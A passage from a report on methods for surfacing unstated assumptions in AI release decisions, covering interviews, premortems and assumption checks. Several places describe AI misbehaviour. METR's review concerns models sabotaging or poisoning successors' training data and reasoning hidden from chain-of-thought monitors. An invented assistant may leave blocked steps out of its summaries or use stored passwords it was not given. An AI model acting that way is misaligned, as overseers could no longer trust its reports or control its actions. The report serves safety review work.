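5. It takes enough extra computing power to get from the precursors to the dangerous capabilities that the tests will catch the precursors in time.
6. The evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms.
7. Their forecasts from the test results are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify the three assumptions about an existing model when the danger is a person misusing it, because experts can work out what such people would try. They are much more doubtful when the danger is a model acting on its own, since it might find a way to cause harm that no human would think of. They also see no rigorous way at present to justify the claims about the order in which capabilities appear or the size of the gap between them.

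They derived this list by analysis and did not interview any safety team, so it shows what a team needs to assume, which may differ from what its members believe. They also call it incomplete. All ten assumptions concern a model's capabilities, whereas the one that failed at Anthropic concerned where a safeguard was running. The list also wouldn't lead a team to A5 in the invented release, the assumption that users report serious failures within a day. A team could start from these ten but would have to add its own assumptions about users and safeguards.

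### Criticism from safety engineering

A good safety case should leave much less to reconstruct, because its writers are supposed to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI alignment researchers have written safety cases so far. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Writing out that argument would require stating its assumptions, for instance that the testers had elicited the model's best performance.

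They mainly object that these safety cases begin too late. Aircraft engineers argue that an engine is safe by pointing to decisions they made throughout its design, and a bird-strike test is only part of the case. People who write alignment safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong. Assumptions that developers made earlier, such as when they chose the training data, may never appear in the case.

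Feakins and colleagues also find it unclear what counts as a hazard. One influential framework covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. If developers know that a model sometimes pursues a badly specified goal, they could count that as a hazard now, or only once the model could cause harm on that scale.

The alignment researchers have a partial defence. That framework is explicitly about decisions to deploy a model, and it was offered as something others could adapt to decisions about training. Anthropic's risk reports also partly answer the main objection, since they cover all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and the company repeats them every few months. But the safety engineers also argue that a developer's organisation and culture matter more as its models become more capable, and the contractor episode supports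 them, because the fault lay in an internal setting and in the vendors' screening of their staff.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) admit in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible, rather than because anyone has conclusively shown that they work. They also warn that a safety case can become a paper exercise, and cite the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006, in which fourteen people died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A company that has released several AI models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption.

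### What experts leave out

The psychological research shows that people who describe their own work in an interview have trouble observing their reasons. They also skip steps. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three expert surgeons teaching an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck. They compared each lesson with a full list of steps that they had compiled from interviews with surgeons. On average, the experts omitted 73 per cent of the decision steps and 51 per cent of the action steps.

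When interviewed, the same surgeons described 44 per cent of the steps unprompted and 66 per cent with prompting. These figures come from only three people and one procedure with five decision steps, so the 73 per cent is a rough estimate. Nobody could calculate an equivalent figure for a safety engineer, because there is no agreed list of the steps in judging a model safe. Still, an interviewer should expect the engineer's first account to leave out many of her decisions, and should plan to go over it more than once.

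### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview about one real incident, which usually takes about two hours. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described it in *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (1989), after Klein's group had used such interviews to study how fire commanders make decisions. In its later form the interviewer goes through the incident four times:

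1. The expert chooses an occasion when her own judgment made a difference, and tells the story without interruption. A safety engineer might choose a release that she nearly delayed because of a strange test result.
2. The interviewer tells the story back to her. Together they draw a timeline and mark the points at which she could have acted differently.
3. At each of these points the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen next, which options she considered and whether the situation reminded her of an earlier one.
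4. The interviewer changes details of the story and asks whether she would have decided differently. He may also ask what a less experienced person would have missed.

For finding assumptions, the most useful question in the third pass is what the engineer expected to happen next. The fourth pass resembles the negation test, applied to a real decision. If the engineer says she would have delayed the release had customers been slow to report faults, she was relying on them to report faults quickly.

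Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method with experienced nurses who looked after premature and seriously ill babies. The nurses described 70 signs that had helped them recognise illness, and 25 of these did not appear in the existing medical research or training literature. So the method can find knowledge that documents lack. However, a nurse sees many babies and soon learns which were ill, whereas a safety engineer has taken part in few releases and may never find out whether a model she approved behaved as she expected.

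Experts also tend to choose dramatic incidents. An interviewer looking for assumptions should also ask about an uneventful approval, because people are less likely to have questioned what they believed at the time.

### Think-aloud protocols

A think-aloud session relies less on memory, because the expert talks while she works. She first practises on an unrelated problem, such as multiplying two numbers. The researcher then gives her the real task, which for a safety engineer might be reading a set of test results and deciding whether to recommend release. She says whatever comes to mind but doesn't stop to explain it. If she falls silent, the researcher says only "keep talking". Afterwards he transcribes the recording, divides it into short segments and sorts them into categories chosen in advance.

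An interviewer can find assumptions by looking for places where a safety team member moves from a result to a prediction. Suppose she says, "It stopped in all of these tests, so it'll stop for customers." She is assuming that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests and that it stops when something blocks its way, and she probably hasn't noticed either assumption.

Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies to test whether talking during a task changes how people perform. Thinking aloud barely affected their accuracy, although it could slow them down. Asking people to explain their thinking tended to improve their performance. A researcher who wants to know how an engineer normally judges a model should therefore avoid asking for reasons during the session. A manager might still ask for reasons if the main goal is a better decision.

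The method captures only what the engineer puts into words. Many release decisions take weeks of meetings and messages, so the method suits shorter tasks, such as reading one evaluation report.

### The repertory grid

The clinical psychologist George Kelly developed the repertory grid in *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* (1955) to find out which distinctions a person uses to make sense of other people. It works just as well for situations. The interviewer doesn't have to ask people what they assume, which helps when they don't know their own assumptions.

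Suppose he writes four situations that the assistant in the invented release might encounter on separate cards. He shows the engineer three of them (a locked folder, a missing file and a customer's request to "tidy up my files") and asks how two are alike and different from the third. She answers that the assistant would stop and ask about the first two but would simply carry on with the third. He writes down both halves of this distinction as the ends of a scale from 1 to 5, and she rates all four situations on it. Then he shows her a different set of three cards, and continues until she has no new distinctions to offer. Her finished grid might look like this:

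| Scale | Locked folder | Missing file | Expired password | "Tidy up my files" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and asks (1) to carries on (5) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| We tested this (1) to we didn't (5) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Customer notices at once (1) to much later (5) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The interviewer compares the rows by adding up the differences between them. The first two rows differ by 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, out of a possible 16. The engineer expects the assistant to behave well in almost exactly the situations the team has tested. The interviewer can ask whether she learned this from the tests or assumes that anything the team tested must be all right by now.

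The last column is more worrying because she thinks the assistant is most likely to carry on anyway when customers would take longest to notice a mistake. If she is right, A5 is likely to fail when the team needs it to hold, although she might never have said so if he had asked her about A5 directly.

The team can also compare grids from several engineers if they all rate the same situations on the same scales. The main weakness is that somebody has to choose the situations, so the grids will leave out any that nobody thinks of, such as a contractor feedback platform.

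### The study of 22 machine-learning practitioners

The evidence is better on how people who build AI systems handle assumptions in their ordinary work. Mothilal and colleagues advertised in online AI communities, received 52 responses and interviewed 22 people with relevant experience for about an hour each. Thirteen were engineers or data scientists and five were managers; the others included designers, ethicists and academics. Ten worked for technology companies.

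In the first part, the researchers asked how participants thought about assumptions, found them and dealt with them. They expected direct questions to miss assumptions that people were unaware of, so in the second part they showed participants passages from the documentation of three large language models (PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2) and asked them to analyse the passages aloud.

Participants mostly examined an assumption after something had surprised them. A technical lead described taking certain things for granted, building a model, and investigating only when its results were better than expected. A lead data scientist said that questions about assumptions often arose only when a result had unexpected consequences for the business. This approach is reasonable if mistakes show up early and are easy to correct. It works badly for a belief like A5, because complaints that arrive slowly don't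 surprise anyone until after the harm has occurred.

Participants kept informal records of their assumptions. Some worked in organisations that required an assumptions section in design documents, while others wrote assumptions in change logs or mentioned them in meetings. A couple knew of dedicated "assumptions trackers", but one participant said these mostly held simple descriptions and the name of the person responsible. People rarely updated the records after acting on an assumption. One technical lead said he rewrote his notes until they were short and clear, then forgot what he had meant.

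Technical staff also often stopped asking what a benchmark measured once they saw a phrase such as "40% higher". A designer described a risk questionnaire whose users realised they could propose a horrific system and still pass if they wrote a plan for controlling the risks. The data scientist who used language models in his work went straight to the technical documentation and benchmarks, and treated the safety reports as "terms and conditions". A safety team that writes its assumptions in a system card can't count on the engineers who build on the model to read them.

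Mothilal and colleagues suggest writing down the goal that each assumption serves, then asking three questions about that goal. In the invented release, the goal is to limit harm during the first month, and the team has chosen to wait for customers to complain. The first question is how the team understands the goal. It may be treating "harm" as something that customers can see. The second is why this action is better than the alternatives, such as paying people to inspect a sample of the assistant's work. The third is why the action would achieve the goal, and the answer is A5. The researchers have not tested whether teams that use this scheme find more assumptions.

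The study has several limits. The participants volunteered for interviews about assumptions, so they may be more interested in them than their colleagues are, and the researchers acknowledge that the topic may have encouraged participants to sound conscientious. The researchers chose the passages and showed everyone the same ones. They generally report their findings as "many" or "most" rather than as counts, and they relied on what people said about their records. Most importantly for AI safety, they did not study the people who decide whether to release a frontier model. Those people may well be more careful, but they have less time before each release.

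### Interviews with frontier safety staff

Nobody appears to have published an interview study of the assumptions that frontier safety teams make. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed dozens of red-teamers, who try to make language models fail, about why and how they attack models. They sorted the methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, but did not ask what red-teamers believe about a model when an attack fails, which is what a safety team would most need to know.

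The closest published example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 sabotaging work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR wrote down ten assumptions that it expected its own assessment to depend on, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation.

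One question put to Anthropic concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If developers penalise a model for writing about misbehaviour, it may learn to leave such thoughts out, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will then miss them. Anthropic first replied that training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Even a written answer to a direct question can therefore be unreliable, and asking for the evidence behind it can reveal the problem.

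METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose beliefs did not differ substantially from the company's answers. One interview is far too few to show that the answers were right, but other reviewers could copy the design, since employees who haven't read the official answers can't simply repeat them.

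METR also found that the report did not explain how Anthropic judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take to poison its successors' training data. METR thought Anthropic's conclusion might depend on this judgment, because existing models might be capable of sabotage if a company took no precautions. It recommended that Anthropic say more clearly which pieces of evidence would have changed its conclusion if they had come out differently.

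### What people know but do not say

Some assumptions are missing from documents because people chose not to mention their doubts. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from various industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Eighty-five per cent could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. They worried most about being seen as troublemakers and about damaging their relationships at work. The sample was small and included no AI safety staff, but there is no obvious reason to expect safety staff to differ.

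In *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), the physicist Richard Feynman describes investigating the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. He asked three NASA engineers and their manager to write down the probability that an engine failure would prevent a shuttle from completing its flight. The engineers' answers were around one in 200 or one in 300. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, then said one in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. If Feynman had asked for an answer aloud, the engineers might have let their manager speak for them.

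Launch dates add to the pressure. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. When the date is already fixed, a tester who doubts that a week is enough may find it easier to write that the tests found no serious problem, which is true, than to state her doubt.

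Employees have complained about legal restrictions too. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them, and they asked for an anonymous way to report risks.

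Published documents can also omit disagreement about the conclusion. Anthropic let one of its models read internal messages and review a draft of the August report. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the decision to raise the company's rating for misalignment risk "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If Anthropic hadn't published the review, readers would have seen only the final rating. Such disputes are useful for identifying assumptions, because people who reach different ratings from the same evidence are probably assuming different things.

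Interviewers can make it easier for people to speak candidly, although nobody has tested the following measures on AI safety teams. Interviewers should not report to anyone who wants the release to go ahead. They should speak to people separately, ask them to write their answers before they hear anyone else's, and agree beforehand on whether managers will see their names. It may also help to ask, "What would have to go wrong for us to regret this release?", since people can answer that without accusing a colleague of a mistake. But withholding names may not keep people anonymous in a small team. If only one person knows that logging is off on a particular platform, everyone will know who reported it.

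## Group procedures for surfacing assumptions, and how they performed in trials

An interviewer collects assumptions from one person at a time. A meeting can combine the assumptions of people who know different things, such as the engineer who tested the assistant and the colleague who runs its logging. But people in a meeting can agree with whoever speaks first, or keep quiet because the manager is in the room. Planners, managers and intelligence analysts have designed several procedures to get the benefits of a meeting without these problems.

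### Assumption-based planning, applied to A4

The RAND method has five steps. The first is to find the important assumptions with the negation test, which A4 ("When something blocks its way, it stops and says so") has already passed. In the remaining steps, the team works out what could make A4 false, how it would notice, what it could do to keep A4 true, and how it could prepare in case A4 turns out to be false anyway.

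In the second step, the team chooses a period, such as the three months until its next risk assessment, and lists what Dewar and colleagues call elements of change. These are events or conditions that differ from today, could plausibly occur within the period and bear on the plan. The team should ask what could happen rather than what will, because people who try to predict tend to settle on one future. To stop Army planners from extrapolating current events, the RAND researchers asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's purpose in it. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter.

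A safety team could borrow this exercise by imagining an engineer who has been away for three months and may ask ten questions before predicting whether the assistant still stops when something blocks it. She might ask whether customers have told it not to bother them, whether the company has updated the model, and whether it can now read stored passwords. Outsiders are useful at this stage because they don't need to know the company to think of changes outside it.

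The table shows what the team might produce from those three questions.

| What could make A4 false | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers tell the assistant not to interrupt them | One customer in twenty has saved such an instruction | Have it list every blocked step when it finishes, whatever the customer has told it | Keep copies of the files it changes for 90 days |
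| An update trains the model to finish more jobs | The updated model gets into a locked folder even once in 200 tests | Reward the model in training for stopping | Keep the old version ready to switch back to |
| The assistant can read passwords stored on the computer | Records show it using a password that the customer did not give it | Block its access to stored passwords | Decide now who would warn the affected customers |

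A signpost is an event or threshold, fixed in advance, that shows an assumption is becoming more likely to fail. Nancy Leveson's leading indicators serve a similar purpose in hazard analysis. Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. The assistant's own summaries of its work would make a poor signpost for A4, because if A4 is false, the assistant is leaving obstacles out of those summaries. Automatic computer logs are better evidence.

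Ambiguity in signposts is harder to avoid. The Army assumed it would remain the main force keeping the peace around the world, and the researchers could find no single event that would show the United Nations taking over. Even several UN interventions in a row might not settle the matter, so the researchers recommended weighing instances for and against. The safety team's third signpost is also ambiguous, since some customers may have wanted the assistant to use a stored password. The team should decide before the release how many cases would make it act, because afterwards people will be tempted to explain away each case.

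Somebody also has to watch for the signposts. The plan for the invented release relies on customers' reports, so nobody is reading the records needed to spot two of them. The team would learn this just by trying to fill in the table.

Dewar and colleagues take their best-known example of signposts from the oil company Shell. In the 1980s Shell was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, which would be profitable only if gas prices held. Cheap Soviet gas could lower prices if the Soviet Union's relations with the West improved. Shell's planners worked out what a reforming Soviet government would look like and who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The account comes from Peter Schwartz, who worked on Shell's scenarios and chose to report this success.

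A shaping action tries to control whether an assumption holds, while a hedging action prepares for its failure. In a later book, Dewar gives the example of a driver with an unreliable car and a dinner to get to. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and joining a breakdown service is a hedging action. People find hedging actions harder to think of, because they have to replan as though the assumption had already failed. RAND advises writing a short, plausible story about a world in which the assumption has failed, and asking what the organisation would wish it had done.

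Dewar also suggests showing the finished list to somebody new, with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. They will often add one that seemed too obvious to the planners to write down.

RAND has no trial showing whether the method works. Dewar and colleagues wrote that following one plan can't prove a planning method's worth without a competing plan for comparison. Dewar reports that a typical application finds one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be assuming the economic boom would continue. The planner was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

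### Strategic assumption surfacing and testing

Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff, who studied management, developed a procedure that relies on disagreement. They described it in *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions* (1981).

1. The organiser divides people into groups, putting those who think alike together so that the groups differ from one another as much as possible.
2. Each group lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone who can affect its preferred strategy or whom the strategy affects. It asks what it has to assume about each of them for the strategy to succeed, and rates the assumptions by importance and certainty.
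3. The groups present their main assumptions to each other. At first they may ask questions only to understand, and then they debate.
4. They negotiate a list of assumptions that everyone can accept. Where they can't agree, they treat the disagreement as a question to investigate.

In one early application, a drug company's managers disagreed about whether to raise, lower or maintain the price of an important product. Much of their disagreement turned out to come from different assumptions about how much doctors cared about price, a question the company could investigate.

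For the invented release, one group might argue for releasing the assistant to everybody and another for starting with a few hundred customers. Listing stakeholders would help both groups by making them think about people other than customers. For example, the assistant can send email, but none of the five assumptions concerns the people who receive it. The first group may be assuming that recipients will recognise a mistaken message and question it.

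The procedure takes longer than the others and needs people who favour different plans. If everyone on the team wants the same release, the organiser must assign someone to argue for a different one, and experiments on dissent suggest that assigned opposition is weaker than genuine opposition.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a simpler procedure. RAND's 2016 review of their methods, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes the key assumptions check as a systematic effort to state and question the assumptions that guide an analyst's reasoning. The US government's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) gives the steps. Analysts write down their main conclusion and list every premise it needs, including unstated ones. They then question each premise:

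- Why are we confident that this is true?
- Under what conditions would it be false?
- Could it have been true in the past but not now?
- If it proved false, how much would our conclusion change?

Finally, they cut the list down to the premises that must be true for the conclusion to hold, and note what new information would make them reconsider.

The primer's example is the October 2002 search for the Washington-area sniper. Investigators and commentators widely assumed the sniper was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The killers were two black men in a blue car. If somebody had listed these assumptions and asked why anyone believed them, the police might have looked at other vehicles sooner.

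The third question suits A3, the assumption that the new assistant has the last model's faults at similar rates. This assumption may have been a good guide for the previous two releases, but it is a bad one if the company has changed how it trains the model. The procedure needs no opposing groups, so a small team could do it in an afternoon. But people usually end up checking their own assumptions, and they may answer "Why are we confident?" with whatever reason sounds best.

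### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein, who helped develop the critical decision method, also devised the premortem. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he presented it as a way to avoid a painful postmortem.

1. The leader makes sure that everyone knows the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has been carried out and has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person works alone for a few minutes, writing down every reason for the failure, including those that would normally be impolite to mention.
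4. Starting with the leader, each person reads out one reason. They keep going round until all the reasons are on a shared list.
5. The leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Facilitators vary the details of the pre-mortem. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a training sheet for American forecasters, allows about an hour and asks the team to imagine a failure so embarrassing that its members are no longer speaking to each other. McDermott (2023), writing for the research organisation MITRE, thinks half an hour is enough. She gives people two minutes to write and asks for reasons more specific than "budget, time, or management". She also accepts only new reasons as the group goes round the room. This saves time, but nobody learns whether one person or six had written the same thing. A facilitator can find out by collecting the papers afterwards.

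MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018) adds a worksheet with questions including which of the team's assumptions were wrong, who knew the project would fail, and when the team realised it had failed. The last question would be useful for the invented release. If the team imagines the assistant deleting files that nobody opens for two months, it has to admit that it would have noticed the failure far too late.

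Johnson-Laird's research gives a reason to expect the premortem to help. He found that people look for counterexamples mainly when a conclusion seems odd, and people who have spent months preparing a release don't find it odd to conclude that it will go well. When the leader announces that the release has failed, they have to imagine a failure they would otherwise not consider.

The exercise also gives people permission to criticise. Collins's *The premortem* retells one of Klein's cases, in which a team was developing software for air campaign planners. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

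Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who ran premortems on American defence plans, warn that the results may leak and that participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. They therefore held their sessions quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. An AI company's lawyers might well prefer the same approach, but a safety team that keeps no record can't check six months later which predicted failures happened, or learn whose predictions to trust.

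### Anchoring, deference and writing alone first

People's judgments tend to stay close to the first figure or idea they meet, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65, even though they knew the number was random. A remark from a respected colleague should have at least as much influence, since people have good reason to take it seriously.

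If the first person to speak at a safety meeting says that the main danger is customers asking for malware, the others will think of further kinds of malicious request. They may spend an hour on those without mentioning locked folders, even though nobody has decided that locked folders are unimportant.

Deference works differently, because people who defer have another idea but don't say it. They may believe a senior colleague knows better or fear the consequences of disagreeing. Feynman avoided this problem at NASA by asking the engineers and their manager to write down their estimates. RAND developed the Delphi method with the same problem in mind. In it, experts answer in writing over several rounds so that no dominant member can sway the group.

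Groups also spend too much time discussing what everybody already knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by giving students information about three candidates in an imaginary election. When every member had all the information, groups usually chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, groups usually failed to put them together and chose somebody else. In a safety team, the most important fact may be known only to the person who runs the contractor platform.

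The third step of the premortem is meant to address these problems. People who write their lists before anyone speaks can't be anchored by each other, and it is easier to read out a criticism than to think of one while the manager is watching. A 1991 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen, Craig Johnson and Eduardo Salas found that people brainstorming in groups produce fewer ideas than the same number working alone. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation on the methods of intelligence analysts, also concluded from a systematic review that working face to face makes people less creative.

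Klein has the leader read out a reason first, which shows that criticism is welcome. Hearing the leader's reason could also lead a nervous engineer to skip the most awkward item on her list. If everyone hands in a copy of their list before the reading starts, the leader can go first without this risk. The same rule would improve the other procedures, none of which requires people to write alone.

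### Longer lists

A trial of a group procedure can measure how many assumptions or risks people list, how confident they are afterwards, or how good their decisions are. Promoters of the premortem often treat a gain in one of these as a gain in the others.

The most quoted figure for the premortem comes from a study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989). They asked people to explain events, describing some as certain to have happened and others as only possible. People gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had already occurred. Setting the event in the past made little difference by itself, so the effect seems to come from certainty. Klein writes that imagining an event in this way "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But as Collins points out, the study did not assess the quality of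 the reasons, so it doesn't show whether they were correct.

Practitioners usually report item counts as well. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, recommended the premortem after almost eight years of use. Its teams had identified up to 60 risks, and worked out how to handle them, in about half a day. Miller says a team reviewing military concepts learned something new from every premortem in a couple of dozen reviews. Neither report had a comparison group, and almost any half-day of careful thought would probably have revealed something new.

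A longer list is still worth having if the team can sort it. Gallop's dissertation on the premortem, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, observes that a project implicitly assumes any risk that nobody has identified. By that reasoning, each real risk the team lists is one it no longer assumes by accident. But the team may remove important items when it shortens the list. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to resist cutting assumptions, and to involve the organisation's leaders if they must, because leaving one out is itself a decision about the plan.

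### Lower confidence

Trials show more consistently that premortems make people less confident in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for dealing with an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The students evaluated it using one of five methods, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list.

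The students then suggested ways to improve the plan, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. This is a slight concern for safety teams, because people who have thought of a fix may feel better about a release before anyone has built the fix. The trial also could not show how confident the students should have been, since nobody carried out the plan.

*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) compared a premortem with an exercise in which people imagine that the plan has succeeded. Fifty-three students evaluated a university's plan for making everyone change their email passwords after a security breach. Those who did the premortem lost more confidence than the others, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference in confidence between people who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups,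 but with so few participants it could easily have missed one.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. A team that has tested its assistant thoroughly might be right to be sure of A4, and a vivid story about failure would then make its judgment worse. It also matters what people do next. In *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi and two colleagues (2021), people who did a premortem were less confident, particularly compared with people who imagined success, but they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as looking up more information. The 2,345 participants, across three experiments and a pilot, made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, or set themselves goals for their health or for solving anagrams.

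The premortem also led people to blame more causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. A safety team might similarly blame a malicious customer or a faulty operating system instead of asking why nobody was reading the logs. The first two questions on MITRE's worksheet work against this tendency, because they are about what "we" did and did not do to cause the failure. Most of these participants worked alone and online, predicting their own success, so the result may not apply to a group examining a shared plan.

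### Better decisions

In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff published the trial whose participants most resemble a safety team. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the premortem, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan was based on a real project that had run into a serious problem that its managers had not foreseen.

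Senior academics scored the teams' work without knowing which method each team had used. They rated every risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a quality risk if it scored above 70 on both. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to identify the risks that the real project had missed. This last result is the most useful because it compares the teams' lists with what actually happened rather than with opinions. But the trial involved only about twenty teams and one scenario, and the engineers knew far more about how torpedoes behave than anyone knows about how a new AI model will behave.

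*Premortem light* describes another trial, which measured performance directly. In it, 48 officer cadets at Michigan Tech attempted six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the rest. With the premortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer overall. The cadets carried out their plans within minutes and saw at once what went wrong, whereas a safety team may not know for months after approving an assistant whether its plan was good.

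Trials of structured disagreement support the same conclusion. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) put 120 MBA students into groups of four to recommend a strategy for a company. Some groups used dialectical inquiry, the kind of debate at the centre of Mason and Mitroff's procedure. Half the group makes a recommendation, the other half builds a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and they argue until they agree. Other groups used devil's advocacy, in which the second half criticises the recommendation but offers no alternative. The rest talked until they reached consensus.

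Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups more highly than those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, perhaps because people building a rival plan must work out what would need to be true for it to succeed. However, the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again. A safety team that chose its procedure by asking members which meeting they liked best could therefore easily choose the one whose results judges would rate lowest.

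In 1989 Schweiger, Sandberg and Paula Rechner repeated the comparison with managers and again found that the arguing groups made better decisions. In both experiments, judges decided which recommendations were better, because no company adopted them.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

A devil's advocate argues against a plan because he was asked to, and everyone knows it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this could replace real disagreement. Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared groups with a member who really held a minority view to groups in which someone played devil's advocate. They tried three versions of the role, including one in which the advocate argued for what he actually believed. Groups with an authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate.

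Nemeth's group found that people who heard a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the view they already held. They may have felt they had now considered the other side. Artner and colleagues warn, based on this research, that devil's advocacy sometimes makes people more confident in the hypothesis they preferred.

Schweiger's team compared devil's advocacy with easy consensus, while Nemeth's compared it with real dissent, so their results are compatible. A team in which everyone agrees will probably do better with an assigned critic than with none. But if one engineer already doubts A4, the leader should ask her to argue against it rather than assign a colleague who has no doubts. To find out who has doubts, the leader could ask everyone to write down before the meeting which of the five assumptions they trust least.

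Unlike a devil's advocate, a real dissenter risks the damage to working relationships that Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin's interviewees feared. The premortem spreads that risk, since everybody in the room has to explain why the plan failed. It may therefore be the easiest way for someone to raise a real doubt, though nobody seems to have tested that in a trial.

### Use in US intelligence agencies

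American intelligence agencies have more experience with these procedures than anyone else. They widely adopted structured analytic techniques after wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The key assumptions check is among the most common. A RAND review found that no agency routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis.

In a pilot study, Artner and colleagues checked 63 documents for signs of a structured technique and judged each against the agencies' own standards for good analysis.

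| Documents | Number reviewed | Number showing a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

The 18 documents that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, many of which assumed that current trends would continue. This is weaker evidence for the techniques than it seems, because most of them were alternative scenarios, and a paper built around several scenarios will naturally discuss several outcomes. The reviewers also knew which documents had used a technique, and they did not check whether any of the analysis proved accurate.

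Only one of the documents was built around an assumptions check. In it, CIA analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely held judgment. For each, they set out the evidence on both sides, what they didn't know, how confident they were, who disagreed, and how much the judgment depended on it. A safety team could use this format for a release decision. By contrast, many of the National Intelligence Council's papers listed their key assumptions at the start but offered no alternative hypotheses. The reviewers also thought one of the council's memos relied on a crucial but debatable assumption and should have weighed the evidence for and against it.

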